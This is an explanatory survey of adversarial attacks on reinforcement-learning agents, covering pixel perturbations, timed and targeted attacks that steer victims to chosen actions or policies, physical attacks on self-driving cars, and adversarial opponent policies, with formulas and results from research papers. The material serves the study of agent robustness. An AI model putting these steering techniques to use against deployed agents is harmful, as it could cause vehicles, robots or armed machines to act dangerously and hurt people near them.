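# How AI agents respond when an adversary manipulates their perception

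## How an AI agent's perception can be manipulated

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Examples include lane-keeping software in a car, a program that plays a video game, a warehouse robot, and a language model that operates a web browser. Because an agent bases its actions on its inputs, anyone who can influence the inputs can influence the actions, often without tampering with the agent itself. Research on manipulating agents' inputs began to grow quickly in 2017, mostly with game-playing programs and simulated robots, and has repeatedly shown that an attacker can make an agent fail. How the agent behaves while it fails is a separate question, and a more urgent one for people near it.

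### The loop an agent runs

A car that keeps itself in its lane repeats a loop of sensing and acting. At any moment the world is in some *state* s, which includes the car's position, the bend of the road and whether the surface is wet. The software has no direct access to s. It gets an *observation* o = h(s), here one camera frame, which the sensor produces from the state. The *policy* π, today usually a trained neural network, maps the observation to an *action* a = π(o), here a steering angle. The car moves, the state changes, and the camera takes another frame. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran this loop on small research vehicles with a camera that took thirty frames a second. For each frame, a network picked a target point on the road and a controller steered towards it.

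Developers often train such policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward r, and training adjusts π to raise the *return*, the total reward over an episode such as one game or one drive. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An attacker manipulates perception by altering the observations directly, or by altering the environment to change the observations it produces.

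The agent under attack is the *victim*. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write the attacked loop roughly like this, with δ for the attacker's disturbance and P for the way the world itself moves on:

a = π(o + δ), next state drawn from P(· | s, a), no element of δ larger than ε

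An *observation attack* changes what the victim observes but not the true state, so it affects what happens only through the actions the victim chooses. For example, if an attacker alters a self-driving car's view of the road, the road stays the same, but the car steers according to the altered view.

### Why a small change to the input can change the output

Researchers first found the weakness in networks that only label pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and altered the pixels by amounts a person could hardly notice. The network then mislabelled the photographs, several of them as "ostrich". The researchers called such inputs *adversarial examples*. Random noise does far less harm. In a test on handwritten digits, networks still classified about half correctly after random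 noise had made the digits hardly readable to people, but classified none correctly after adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why small changes to an input can mislead a network. Suppose part of the network multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker can shift each value by at most ε. If the attacker shifts every value by the full ε, giving each shift the same sign as its weight, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with n even though each shift stays tiny.

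An input of four images of 84 by 84 pixels, a common format for game-playing networks, has 28,224 values. If ε is 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the weights have size 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, the aligned shifts move the sum by 2.8. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.017, or 1/168 as much. A shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

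Real networks compute more than one weighted sum, and not all researchers accept that near-linearity makes them vulnerable. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved for a simple synthetic data set that a given rate of ordinary errors limits how far the average input can be from the nearest error, whatever the model. The vulnerability would then follow from ordinary test error and the geometry of many dimensions, though the proof covers only the synthetic data set. The disagreement matters less for predicting how an agent will behave, because under both explanations the inputs that cause errors lie close to ordinary inputs, in directions that random testing will seldom find.

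The idea reached agents a little over three years later. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases, shifts of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. When they let the attack make large changes to a few pixels, the most effective change in one frame of Pong was to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) followed within weeks with *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and Kos and Song (2017) independently reached similar results in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark paper, credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration. Defences have not solved the problem. *On the Tension Between Optimality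 and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which agents trained specifically for robustness were still vulnerable to attack.

An early experiment by Kos and Song suggests that an agent's response to a manipulated frame may be hard to predict. They altered a single frame of Pong by varying amounts in an adversarial direction and a random one, and charted which action the policy chose. The chart was fragmented, with "up", "down" and "do nothing" close together. Further training on noisy or adversarial frames did not make the chart smoother, and seemed to fragment it more. If an attacker's disturbance is slightly off, the agent may therefore take a different wrong action from the one the attacker intended. This inference is tentative because it rests on charts of single frames from one game.

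### From a wrong label to a wrong course

An agent's wrong action changes the state of the world and therefore what the agent observes and must act on next, whereas a wrong label on a photograph has no such effect. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) quantifies this risk for policies that learn by copying an expert. If the policy errs with probability p on the observations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²p mistakes over T steps, because a single mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went. With p at 1 percent and a run of 100 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

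That figure is a worst case, and it can occur without an attacker. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same drift in current robot policies. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes it in agents built on language models and gives the usual remedy, which is to train the learner on the states it reaches by itself. With this training, the number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square.

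An attacker can also choose when to disturb the agent's input. In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, a small disturbance at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, does the agent no harm. At step 84, when the ball is about to arrive, a disturbance changes the agent's move from "up" to "down", and the agent loses the point. By attacking only when the policy strongly favored one action, Lin and colleagues did as much damage as an attack on every frame while attacking a quarter as often.

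But the loop can correct errors as well as multiply them. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that a disturbance that fools a car in one frame can fail in the next, and the car then corrects itself. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested stickers that hide STOP signs from object detectors. They filmed printed signs along a real road, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and used those miss rates to simulate a car with tracking, planning and braking. The most effective sticker had a success rate of 71.2 percent against its detector, but none of the stickers made the simulated car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

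The 71.2 percent looks even weaker next to the detection rates that Wang and colleagues list by distance. It equals the average miss rate across their nine distance bands, but the average for a clean sign is already 66.4 percent, because this detector never picked up a sign beyond 20 metres. At close range, where the car has to decide whether to brake, the detectors still found the signs often enough for the tracking software to register them in time. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the stickers around the braking distance and the rest of the driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70 percent. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) had already criticised typical studies for measuring only prediction error, and not whether the car left its lane or crashed. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing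 whether it counts perception errors or driving failures.

### Three routes to the victim's perception

An attacker can alter the data after an agent's sensor has produced it, alter the scene before the sensor records it, or behave misleadingly in an environment it shares with the agent. These methods require very different levels of access.

An attacker needs access inside the system to alter the data. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) mentions malicious code in the software that processes camera images, and interference with images sent from robot to computer. Such access lets the attacker change a single pixel in a single frame. It is also the only way to make the 0.001 shifts in Huang's experiments, since saving the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase them. But an attacker with this much access may not need to deceive the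 agent, and could control its actions directly. Nguyen and colleagues, who assume that the break-in has already happened, got their largest steering deviation (0.72 on the vehicle's steering scale) by overwriting the steering command after the network had run.

An attacker who alters the physical scene needs access to the road but does not have to tamper with the software. Examples include stickers on signs and the projector Nguyen and colleagues used to cast fake lane lines onto their track. The projected lines shifted the steering by 0.27 on average, against 0.42 for their stronger attack on the pixels. The comparison is rough because the pixel attack could make large changes, altering each value by more than a fifth of the full brightness range. Its calculations also ran on the vehicle's own processor and cut the frame rate by 68.5 percent, so some of the deviation may be due to lag. The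 projector attack is interesting because it exploits no quirk of the network, which followed the lane lines as it was designed to. Physical alterations must keep working as distance, angle and light change, and the STOP-sign stickers fell short of this.

An adversary can mislead an agent simply by acting in the same environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Policies* that a pedestrian cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear, and a trader cannot change how other people's orders appear. Both can still act in ways that the victim will observe. An *adversarial policy* is a way of acting, found by optimisation against a particular victim, that makes the victim act badly because of what it observes. The victim's observations are accurate, since the opponent's body really is where the sensors place it, so a check for tampered data would find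 nothing wrong. The attacker does have to train the policy beforehand. Gleave and colleagues did this through repeated play against a fixed victim, using less than 3 percent of the time steps that had gone into training the victims. They argue that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it.

The knowledge an attacker needs beforehand is separate from the access it needs during the attack. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and internal parameters. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but may have anything from unlimited trial runs against the victim to no contact with it. Huang and colleagues trained their own policy, or *surrogate model*, for the same game, computed disturbances against it, and applied them to the victim. The less the surrogate had in common with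 the victim, the less harm the disturbances did, though the harm was still considerable in most games. Fan and colleagues also prepared their attack without trial runs against the victim, using a matching environment for practice and twenty recorded episodes of safe behaviour. Their attack beat others with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions, and in 7 of those 12 it also beat attacks that used the victim's internals.

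Keeping the parameters secret is thus weak protection. However, an attacker who tests on a surrogate learns only how the surrogate responds, and has to guess how the victim will respond until the attack is under way.

### Predicting the result and predicting the behaviour

An attacker may claim to know in advance that the victim's score will drop or that its car will leave its lane. Predicting what the victim will do along the way is a much stronger claim, and a good record of predicting results does little to support it. The return reduces a whole episode to one number, and very different episodes can have the same return. For example, a car that stops dead in its lane and a car that swerves into oncoming traffic have both failed at lane keeping.

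The gap is partly due to the methods. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversary at the end of each game for winning, and did not specify what the victim should do in response. In some games the adversary won while lying crumpled on the ground. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows a moment in an Atari game when different attacks cause the same victim to take different actions. The victim's best move is to stay and shoot, and its worst is to stay without shooting, which can get it killed. An attack that only pushes the victim off its best action may not produce the worst one.

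Summary figures can obscure how an agent behaves, even when they measure safety directly. Fan and colleagues note that a robot under attack can break its safety limits more often with no fall in task reward. They also warn that an attack that ends the episode early can reduce the total number of violations while making each step more dangerous.

An *off-target response* is any behaviour by a manipulated victim that the attacker did not intend. It may be harmless, as when a robot freezes, or aggressive in a way that neither the attacker nor the builder foresaw. Anyone planning an attack, a deployment or a policy therefore needs to know when a deceived agent's behaviour cannot be predicted or controlled, even if the result can be.

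## Specifying what the attack is meant to make the agent do

Many published attacks barely specify a target, and without one, a response can't be called off-target. In an *untargeted attack*, the attacker tries to cause any wrong action or lower the victim's return. In a *targeted attack*, the attacker tries to cause a particular action, destination or pattern of behaviour. The less the attacker specifies, the more the resulting behaviour depends on the victim's own network. An attacker who aims only to cause damage may also end up harming both sides.

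### The decision process under attack

Researchers usually describe observation attacks with a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of the agent's loop, with states, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action changes the state. The adversarial version adds a set B(s), which contains the false states that the attacker may show the victim when the true state is s. This set usually covers everything within a distance ε of s. In the notation of Qiaoben and colleagues, the attacker chooses a function h that replaces each true state with a false one:

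‖h(s) − s‖ ≤ ε for every state s

If π(a | s) is the probability that the undisturbed victim takes action a in state s, the disturbed victim behaves like an agent with a different policy:

π_h(a | s) = π(a | h(s))

The reward and the next state still depend on the true state s.

The attacker can only trigger actions that the victim would already take in some state within ε of the true one. If every permitted disturbance makes an armed robot either hold its position or open fire, an attacker cannot make it retreat, however well it optimises the disturbance. A larger ε gives the attacker more actions to choose from, but it also makes the disturbance easier to notice.

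### Any wrong action, or the lowest return

Huang and colleagues used the loosest objective. Let a* be the action that the victim prefers on the clean observation o. The attack looks for the disturbance δ that makes a* as improbable as possible:

maximise −log π(a* | o + δ), with no element of δ larger than ε

Huang and colleagues approximated the answer in one step, by shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that raised this quantity. The formula contains only one action, a*, so the attacker does not control what the victim does instead. That depends on which alternative the victim's network favours near the original input. They measured the average score over ten episodes, and that score does not show which actions replaced the preferred ones.

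Similar tests now cover robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) applied universal perturbations, meaning one fixed disturbance for all observations, to several such policies on three manipulation tasks, Lift, Can and Square. One was a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It succeeded in 100, 99 and 96 percent of trials on the three tasks with random noise on its input, and in 97, 0 and 12 percent with a perturbation computed against it. The effect of the same attack method therefore varied greatly by task, and the paper notes that a task with a larger margin of error tolerates larger disturbances to the actions.

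An attacker can instead ask for the lowest return over the whole episode:

minimise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] over all permitted h, with actions drawn from π_h

E stands for the average over the chance events in the episode. This objective can conflict with making the victim take a wrong action at every step. Qiaoben and colleagues show this with a small grid on which one square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. The best and worst routes pass through the same square, and both leave it by moving right. An attack that stops the victim from taking its preferred action at every step prevents it from moving right there, so it never reaches the −1. To cause the worst result, the attacker has to let the victim make the correct move at that square.

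An attacker who wants the agent to earn the lowest possible return therefore needs to know how the world will respond several steps ahead. Qiaoben and colleagues first train a separate agent with the sign of the reward reversed, so that it learns to earn as little as possible. Then, at each step of the attack, they look for the disturbance that brings the victim's action probabilities closest to those of this losing agent. In effect, the attack aims to make the victim follow a complete policy, although that policy is chosen only for its low return.

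### A chosen action at a chosen moment

The timed attack by Lin and colleagues, which did its damage while disturbing a quarter of the frames, fixes somewhat more. It measures how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s), taken over the actions a

When c(s) reaches a threshold β, the attacker looks for a small disturbance that makes the least favourite action the preferred one.

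The method relies on the victim's own judgement to decide both when an action matters and which action would do the most harm. This makes sense if the victim is well trained and the attacker only wants it to do badly. It also means that the attacker pushes the victim towards the action it has most firmly learned to avoid.

Papers differ in which attacks they call "targeted". Lin and colleagues' timed attack specifies an action for each frame it alters, but Qiaoben and colleagues class it as untargeted because they see it as pushing the victim towards a suboptimal action rather than the worst case. A reader who sees "targeted" in a paper's title should check how much of the behaviour the attacker chose.

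### A chosen destination

In their "enchanting" attack, Lin and colleagues tried to bring the victim from its current state to a chosen state s_g after H steps:

minimise D(s_{t+H}, s_g)

Here D is the distance between the final game screen and the desired one. The attacker has to plan a sequence of actions and then deceive the victim into taking them. Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict future video frames from a sequence of actions. They sampled 2,000 possible sequences, kept the 400 whose predicted final frames were closest to the desired one, sampled again around those, and took the best. They then altered the current frame so that the victim would take the first action of the plan. After the victim acted, they discarded the rest of the plan and made a new one from the new frame, in case the victim had not taken the intended action.

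For destinations fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of five Atari games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the video predictions were less accurate. Those predictions limited the attack in both games, so better control over the victim's network would not have fixed the problem.

The 70 percent figure may overstate how well the attack works. To produce a destination, Lin and colleagues saved the game, played random actions for H steps and recorded where the agent ended up. Every destination was therefore reachable, and none was chosen because the victim would normally avoid it. They also don't report how often the victim would have ended up within the same tolerance without the attack. An Atari screen changes little over one or five steps, so some of the short-range successes might have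 happened anyway.

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also steered agents to chosen destinations, but by altering the victim's commands after it had issued them. The victim's perception stayed accurate. They trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step equal to the reduction in distance to its goal:

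reward = ‖d_{t−1}‖ − ‖d_t‖, minus 1 if the victim reaches its own goal

Each arrival at the attacker's goal earned a reward of 1. In one simulated navigation task, the better version of the attack brought the victim to the attacker's goal about 11 times per 1,000-step episode, while the victim reached its own goal less than once. In a task with more complex, car-like dynamics, the victim reached the attacker's goal 5.5 times on average and its own goal 4.7 times, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

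Lee and colleagues explain that this kind of control is difficult when the victim sees the true state, because the victim notices at the next step that it is off course, and its correction may cancel the disturbance. They argue that an observation attack avoids this problem because a victim that sees a false state does not notice any error to correct. But their argument assumes optimal disturbances. If one disturbance fails and the victim responds to something close to the real scene, it may well start steering back.

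### A chosen policy

The strictest objective fixes what the victim should do in every state. The attacker supplies a target policy π† and tries to make the disturbed victim match it. In each state, the attack minimises a measure of the difference between two sets of action probabilities, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D_KL(π_h ‖ π†) = Σ π_h(a | s) log [π_h(a | s) / π†(a | s)], summed over the actions a

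The divergence is zero when the probabilities match and large when the victim often takes an action that the target policy almost never takes. Qiaoben and colleagues use this formula in their second stage, with the losing agent as π†.

*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) showed that an attacker can compute disturbances, or masks, in advance, one for each action in a game. The mask δ_a for action a was computed from 10,000 recorded observations by maximising the average of log π(a | o + δ_a), where π is the victim's policy, with a limit on how much any pixel could change and a penalty on the mask's overall size. During the game, the target policy picks an action based on the true observation, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the frame before the victim sees it. The attacker alters only the newest frame, although the victim bases each decision on the last four.

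Hussenot and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, an early reinforcement learning algorithm for Atari games, to make them follow a policy trained with Rainbow, a later algorithm. They picked Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, games in which Rainbow scores clearly higher than DQN. Clumsy interference would normally lower a victim's score, so a rise to Rainbow's level suggested that the victim was following Rainbow's policy. With strong enough masks, the victim took the intended action more than 99 percent of the time and its score reached Rainbow's. A cruder attack, which was slower to apply because it computed a new disturbance for every frame, produced the intended action up to about 75 percent of the time in Space Invaders, and its victims did not reach Rainbow's score in any of the games.

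Even with CopyCAT, the victim's score never reached Rainbow's when the masks were weaker and produced the intended action about 85 percent of the time. An attack can therefore succeed on most individual actions without producing the overall behaviour the attacker specified.

The positive result also has limits. The score is only a stand-in for behaviour. The target was a competent player of the same game, so the attack did not have to make the victim take actions it had been trained to avoid. Hussenot and colleagues also attacked untrained victims with random weights, whose behaviour was much further from Rainbow's, but untrained networks were easier to fool. The main experiments required access to the victim's internal parameters, and a preliminary version of the attack that did not use them worked less well.

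An attacker also has to finish each calculation before the victim acts. In one walking task in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), the limit was 7.9 milliseconds, and one established method needed 20. A universal perturbation took 8.75 seconds to prepare but then only 0.03 milliseconds to apply. A simple one-step method also met the limit, at 0.3 milliseconds. Speed therefore limits the more elaborate attacks but is no longer much of an obstacle in general.

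More recent work has tried to control behaviour with less knowledge of the victim. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) starts from demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants. It uses imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying examples, to train an attacker whose disturbances make the victim reproduce the demonstrations. The method works with limited access to the victim's policy and is not tied to a particular environment. *RAT* (2025), which also aims at specific behaviours, argues that rewards are usually too generic to capture complex safety requirements, so the older objective of only reducing reward may lead an attacker to a poor strategy where precise behaviour matters.

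### When a targeted attack does more damage

Targeted attacks can lower the victim's return further than untargeted ones, even though choosing a target would seem to restrict the attacker. Qiaoben and colleagues compared the two kinds on four simulated walking robots, using the same limit on the disturbance for every attack on a given robot. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, where a lower return means a stronger attack.

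| Attack | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5,861 | 3,290 | 4,491 | 7,102 |
| Better of two untargeted attacks | 1,648 | 1,833 | 902 | 1,799 |
| Targeted, guided by the victim's normal prospects | 5,071 | 2,090 | 4,131 | 5,584 |
| Targeted, copying an agent trained to lose | −841 | 112 | −30 | −315 |

Specifying an action helps the attacker only if the action is well chosen. The attack that copied a losing agent beat both untargeted attacks on every robot. But the other targeted attack in the table did worse than the better untargeted attack on every robot, and it hardly hurt the victim on Ant. It chose its target actions by estimating what would follow if the victim behaved normally afterwards, and those estimates are poor guides because the victim does not behave normally under a continuing attack.

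Qiaoben and colleagues also prove that a targeted attacker can induce every policy that an untargeted attacker can, given "an appropriate noise level" and a suitable set of target policies. The proof removes the limits on both, so it describes a very powerful attacker and does not settle what happens when ε is small. They also prove that their method will beat a rival under conditions that require the disturbed victim's action probabilities to stay close to the losing agent's in every state.

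The Atari results are less uniform. In Space Invaders, one type of victim averaged 166 points under the best targeted attack and 172 under the best untargeted one. This difference is too small to separate the two attacks, given five episodes per attack and standard deviations above 30. Another type of victim averaged zero under the targeted attack and about 80 under the best untargeted one.

"Stronger" in all these comparisons means that the victim's return was lower. An attacker outside the laboratory usually wants something else.

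### When the victim's worst outcome is also the attacker's

Take an invented case. An armed machine guards a position, and an attacker disturbs its sensors in the hope of making it leave. The machine can hold, withdraw or engage, with these payoffs:

| Victim's action | Payoff to victim | Payoff to attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw | −1 | +1 |
| Engage | −5 | −4 |

The attacker wants the machine to withdraw. But if the attacker uses an attack that minimises the machine's return, and the attack works perfectly, the machine engages. The machine gets −5, which is complete success by the usual measures, but the attacker gets −4, its worst possible result and worse than if it had left the sensors alone.

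Lin's timed attack leads to the same mistake in a different way. A machine trained on these payoffs would rank engagement last. The attacker would wait until the machine's preference against engaging was strongest, then try to make it engage.

An attack that seeks any wrong action leaves the result to the machine's network. The machine prefers to hold, so a successful disturbance makes it either withdraw or engage. If it engages with probability q, the attacker's average payoff is

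(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4) = 1 − 5q

This is negative whenever q is above 20 percent. The untargeted objective contains nothing that would keep q below that level.

Zero-sum games hide the problem because the victim's loss is always the attacker's gain. If the invented case were zero-sum, engagement would give the attacker +5, and the attack that hurt the victim most would also help the attacker most. Pong works this way, since each point the victim loses is a point for its opponent. In the contests that Gleave and colleagues used for their adversarial policies, one side likewise wins when the other loses. Many other test environments have no second player, and researchers count the victim's lost reward as the attacker's gain, so the problem can't appear there either.

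Looking at some of the outcomes might not reveal the problem either. In the invented case, the two sides' payoffs sum to zero when the machine holds or withdraws, but not when it engages. If the machine only held or withdrew during trials, the results would fit a zero-sum game perfectly, and the mismatch would appear only when it first engaged.

The mathematical remedy is simple. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the attacker a reward function of its own, g(s, a, r), which can depend on the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward r. The attacker then solves

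maximise E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …]

Setting g = −r gives the lowest-return attack. Setting g to 1 when the victim does what π† prescribes, and to 0 otherwise, gives the chosen-policy attack. In the invented case, the attacker would use the right-hand column of the table as g. The best attack then makes the victim withdraw, if some permitted disturbance can do so. If the attacker can only make the victim hold or engage, the best choice is to refrain from attacking. Filling in the column is difficult in practice because someone has to put a value on an engagement before it happens.

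An attacker who has correctly chosen withdrawal as the goal must still consider what the machine does when the attack fails. Suppose two attacks each make the machine withdraw 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent of cases, the machine holds under attack A and engages under attack B. The attacker's average payoff is 0.9 with A and 0.5 with B. CopyCAT's formula would give both attacks the same score because it depends only on the probability of the intended action. The divergence can distinguish between them. If the target policy withdraws with probability 0.98, holds with 0.019 and engages with 0.001, the divergence is about 0.09 for A and 0.38 for B. An attacker who wants to rule out a particular response therefore has to include that response in the objective.

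### How steering errors accumulate

Most plans require more than one action. If an attacker gets the intended action with 95 percent probability at each of 50 steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole sequence right is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percent. A deviation is already more likely than not by the fourteenth step. For a 90 percent chance of getting all 50 actions, the attacker would need to succeed 99.8 percent of the time at each step.

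Independence is a strong assumption, because errors may cluster in particular scenes or runs. If the attack works perfectly in 95 percent of runs and fails throughout the rest, the success rate is 95 percent both per step and for the whole sequence. Errors can also spread more evenly than chance would produce, so that every run contains at least one and no full sequence succeeds. A 95 percent rate per step is therefore compatible with any rate from 0 to 95 percent for 50 steps, and only data on complete runs can narrow that range.

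The calculation has limited relevance because attackers seldom need one exact sequence of actions. An attacker who can observe the victim can respond to an error by pursuing the same goal another way. Lin and colleagues did this by replanning after every step, and CopyCAT does it because the target policy chooses each action from the current observation. If CopyCAT induced the intended action 99 percent of the time and errors were independent, the chance of 50 correct actions in a row would be only 61 percent, yet its victims still reached the target policy's score over whole games.

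The choice of goal can greatly change an attack's chance of success. In a simple model, the victim moves along a line, and the attacker pushes it forward at every step, even after an error. Each step takes the victim one square forward with probability 0.95 and one square back with probability 0.05. The chance of 50 forward moves in a row is 8 percent. But if the attacker only needs the victim to be at least 40 squares along after 50 steps, which allows for up to five errors, the chance of success is 96 percent.

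An attacker needs timely information to correct course. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* shows that an attacker can keep track of everything an optimal attack needs with a constant amount of memory, as long as it can observe the interaction between the victim and its environment. This is easy to arrange in a simulator. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign and leaves cannot observe the interaction at all, and one who watches from a distance may learn of an error several steps late. Early errors probably matter most, since they leave the most time for the victim to depart from the attacker's plan. Similarly, Yamabe and colleagues prove that how well a defence works depends on how sensitive the policy is to changes in its input, particularly early in the run.

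Some errors cannot be corrected, however quickly the attacker notices them. In the earlier example of a machine that can hold, withdraw or engage, suppose the attacker needs 50 steps to walk the machine away from its position. At each step the attacker gets the action it intends 95 percent of the time, and the machine opens fire in one out of ten misses. That is a 0.5 percent chance of firing per step, or a 22 percent chance of at least one engagement over 50 independent steps. Even if the attacker corrects every other error and the machine always withdraws when it has not fired, the average payoff is 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × (−4), or about −0.1, which is slightly worse than not attacking.

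## Testing whether an opponent's behaviour can mislead the agent

An attacker who cannot reach an agent's sensors or software can still try to mislead it through behaviour the agent observes. Researchers test whether this works by training an opponent against the agent and watching whether the agent fails. It is harder to find out why the agent failed, because besides misleading the agent, an opponent can win by playing well, by getting in the way, or by behaving oddly, in which case any unfamiliar behaviour would have worked as well.

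### Turning two players into one

When two players learn at the same time, the best move for each keeps changing. Gleave and colleagues avoided this by attacking victims that had finished learning. Suppose that in state s the adversary takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_ν, and that T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν) is the probability that the next state is s′. A victim with a fixed policy π_ν always responds to a given state with the same action probabilities, so the attacker can fold the victim into the rules of the world:

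T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_ν(a_ν | s) T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν), summed over the victim's actions a_ν

The victim is now part of the environment, and only the adversary has choices to make. The adversary can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning without knowing the victim's internal parameters. But it learns to beat this particular victim. If the developers retrain the victim, T_α changes, and what the adversary learned may stop working.

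The victims were simulated robots that another group had trained and released. They had learned for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps by *self-play*, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents. Each robot observed the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The other two are sumo contests, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots called ants.

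The adversaries trained for only 20 million steps, and training one took about eight hours on four processor cores. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 percent of games as the blocker, while a normal blocker won 47 percent. The adversary never stood up, and the runner fell without being touched. The 86 percent comes from 1,000 games with the best of five adversaries trained from different random starting points, so an attacker who trains only one might do worse.

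### Blinding the victim

To test whether the runner fell because of what it saw, Gleave and colleagues made a masked version of it with the same policy. The masked runner's input always showed the opponent in a typical starting position, whatever the opponent was doing.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

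Masking the runner's view of its opponent made it do worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but against the adversary the masked runner won 99 percent of games. The mask changed only the runner's observation of its opponent, so the adversary must have been winning through that observation. An ideal reasoner never does worse for having more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the runner's network had not learned to ignore an opponent lying on the floor.

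Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler opponents, to test whether any strange behaviour would beat the agent. One took random actions and the other applied no force to its joints. Each won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary usually won, although it spent the game on the ground like the opponent that applied no force.

These controls are less informative in the other games. Both simple opponents also won less than 1 percent of sumo contests, but a player that falls over loses at sumo, so they would probably have lost whatever the victim did. In Kick and Defend they won 30 to 50 percent of the time. Some of the adversary's wins there may have happened only because its behaviour was unfamiliar to the victim, or because the kicker would have missed anyway.

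The researchers then recorded 128 internal values, or *activations*, from each victim's network at every time step, and fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent. Of all the opponents, the adversary produced the activations that were least likely under this model. But the random opponent's activations were only slightly more likely, and that opponent hardly ever won at You Shall Not Pass. Unusual activations therefore accompany the failure but do not seem to be enough to cause it. In humanoid sumo, even some normal opponents produced activations as unusual as the random opponent's, which makes attacks harder to detect this way.

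The adversaries did much worse against the ants than against the humanoids. An ant's observation of its opponent's joints contains 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of their input. However, stability may also explain some of the difference, since a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple than a two-legged one.

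### The victim that charged a kneeling opponent

In humanoid sumo, an adversary that falls over loses, so it could not lie on the ground. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims tried to tackle it, and fell over doing so in 88 percent of games.

The victim charged an opponent that was kneeling in place, but the kneeling may not have made it more aggressive. A sumo player wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen, so training had rewarded this victim for knocking opponents down. Gleave and colleagues do not report how often it tackled normal opponents. If it tackled them just as often, the kneeling only made its usual attack fail. The 88 percent also depends on a rule change by Gleave and colleagues, who counted a fall before any contact as a loss, whereas the game's original designers had counted it as a draw.

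The attacker rewarded only winning, not a tackle, so the adversary would have earned just as much if the victim had stumbled backwards or frozen and toppled over. The other two victims had learned the same game from different random starting points, and the adversaries won 62 and 45 percent of games against them, less than the best normal opponents did. An attacker who tested only one victim would have had a poor idea of how the other two would respond.

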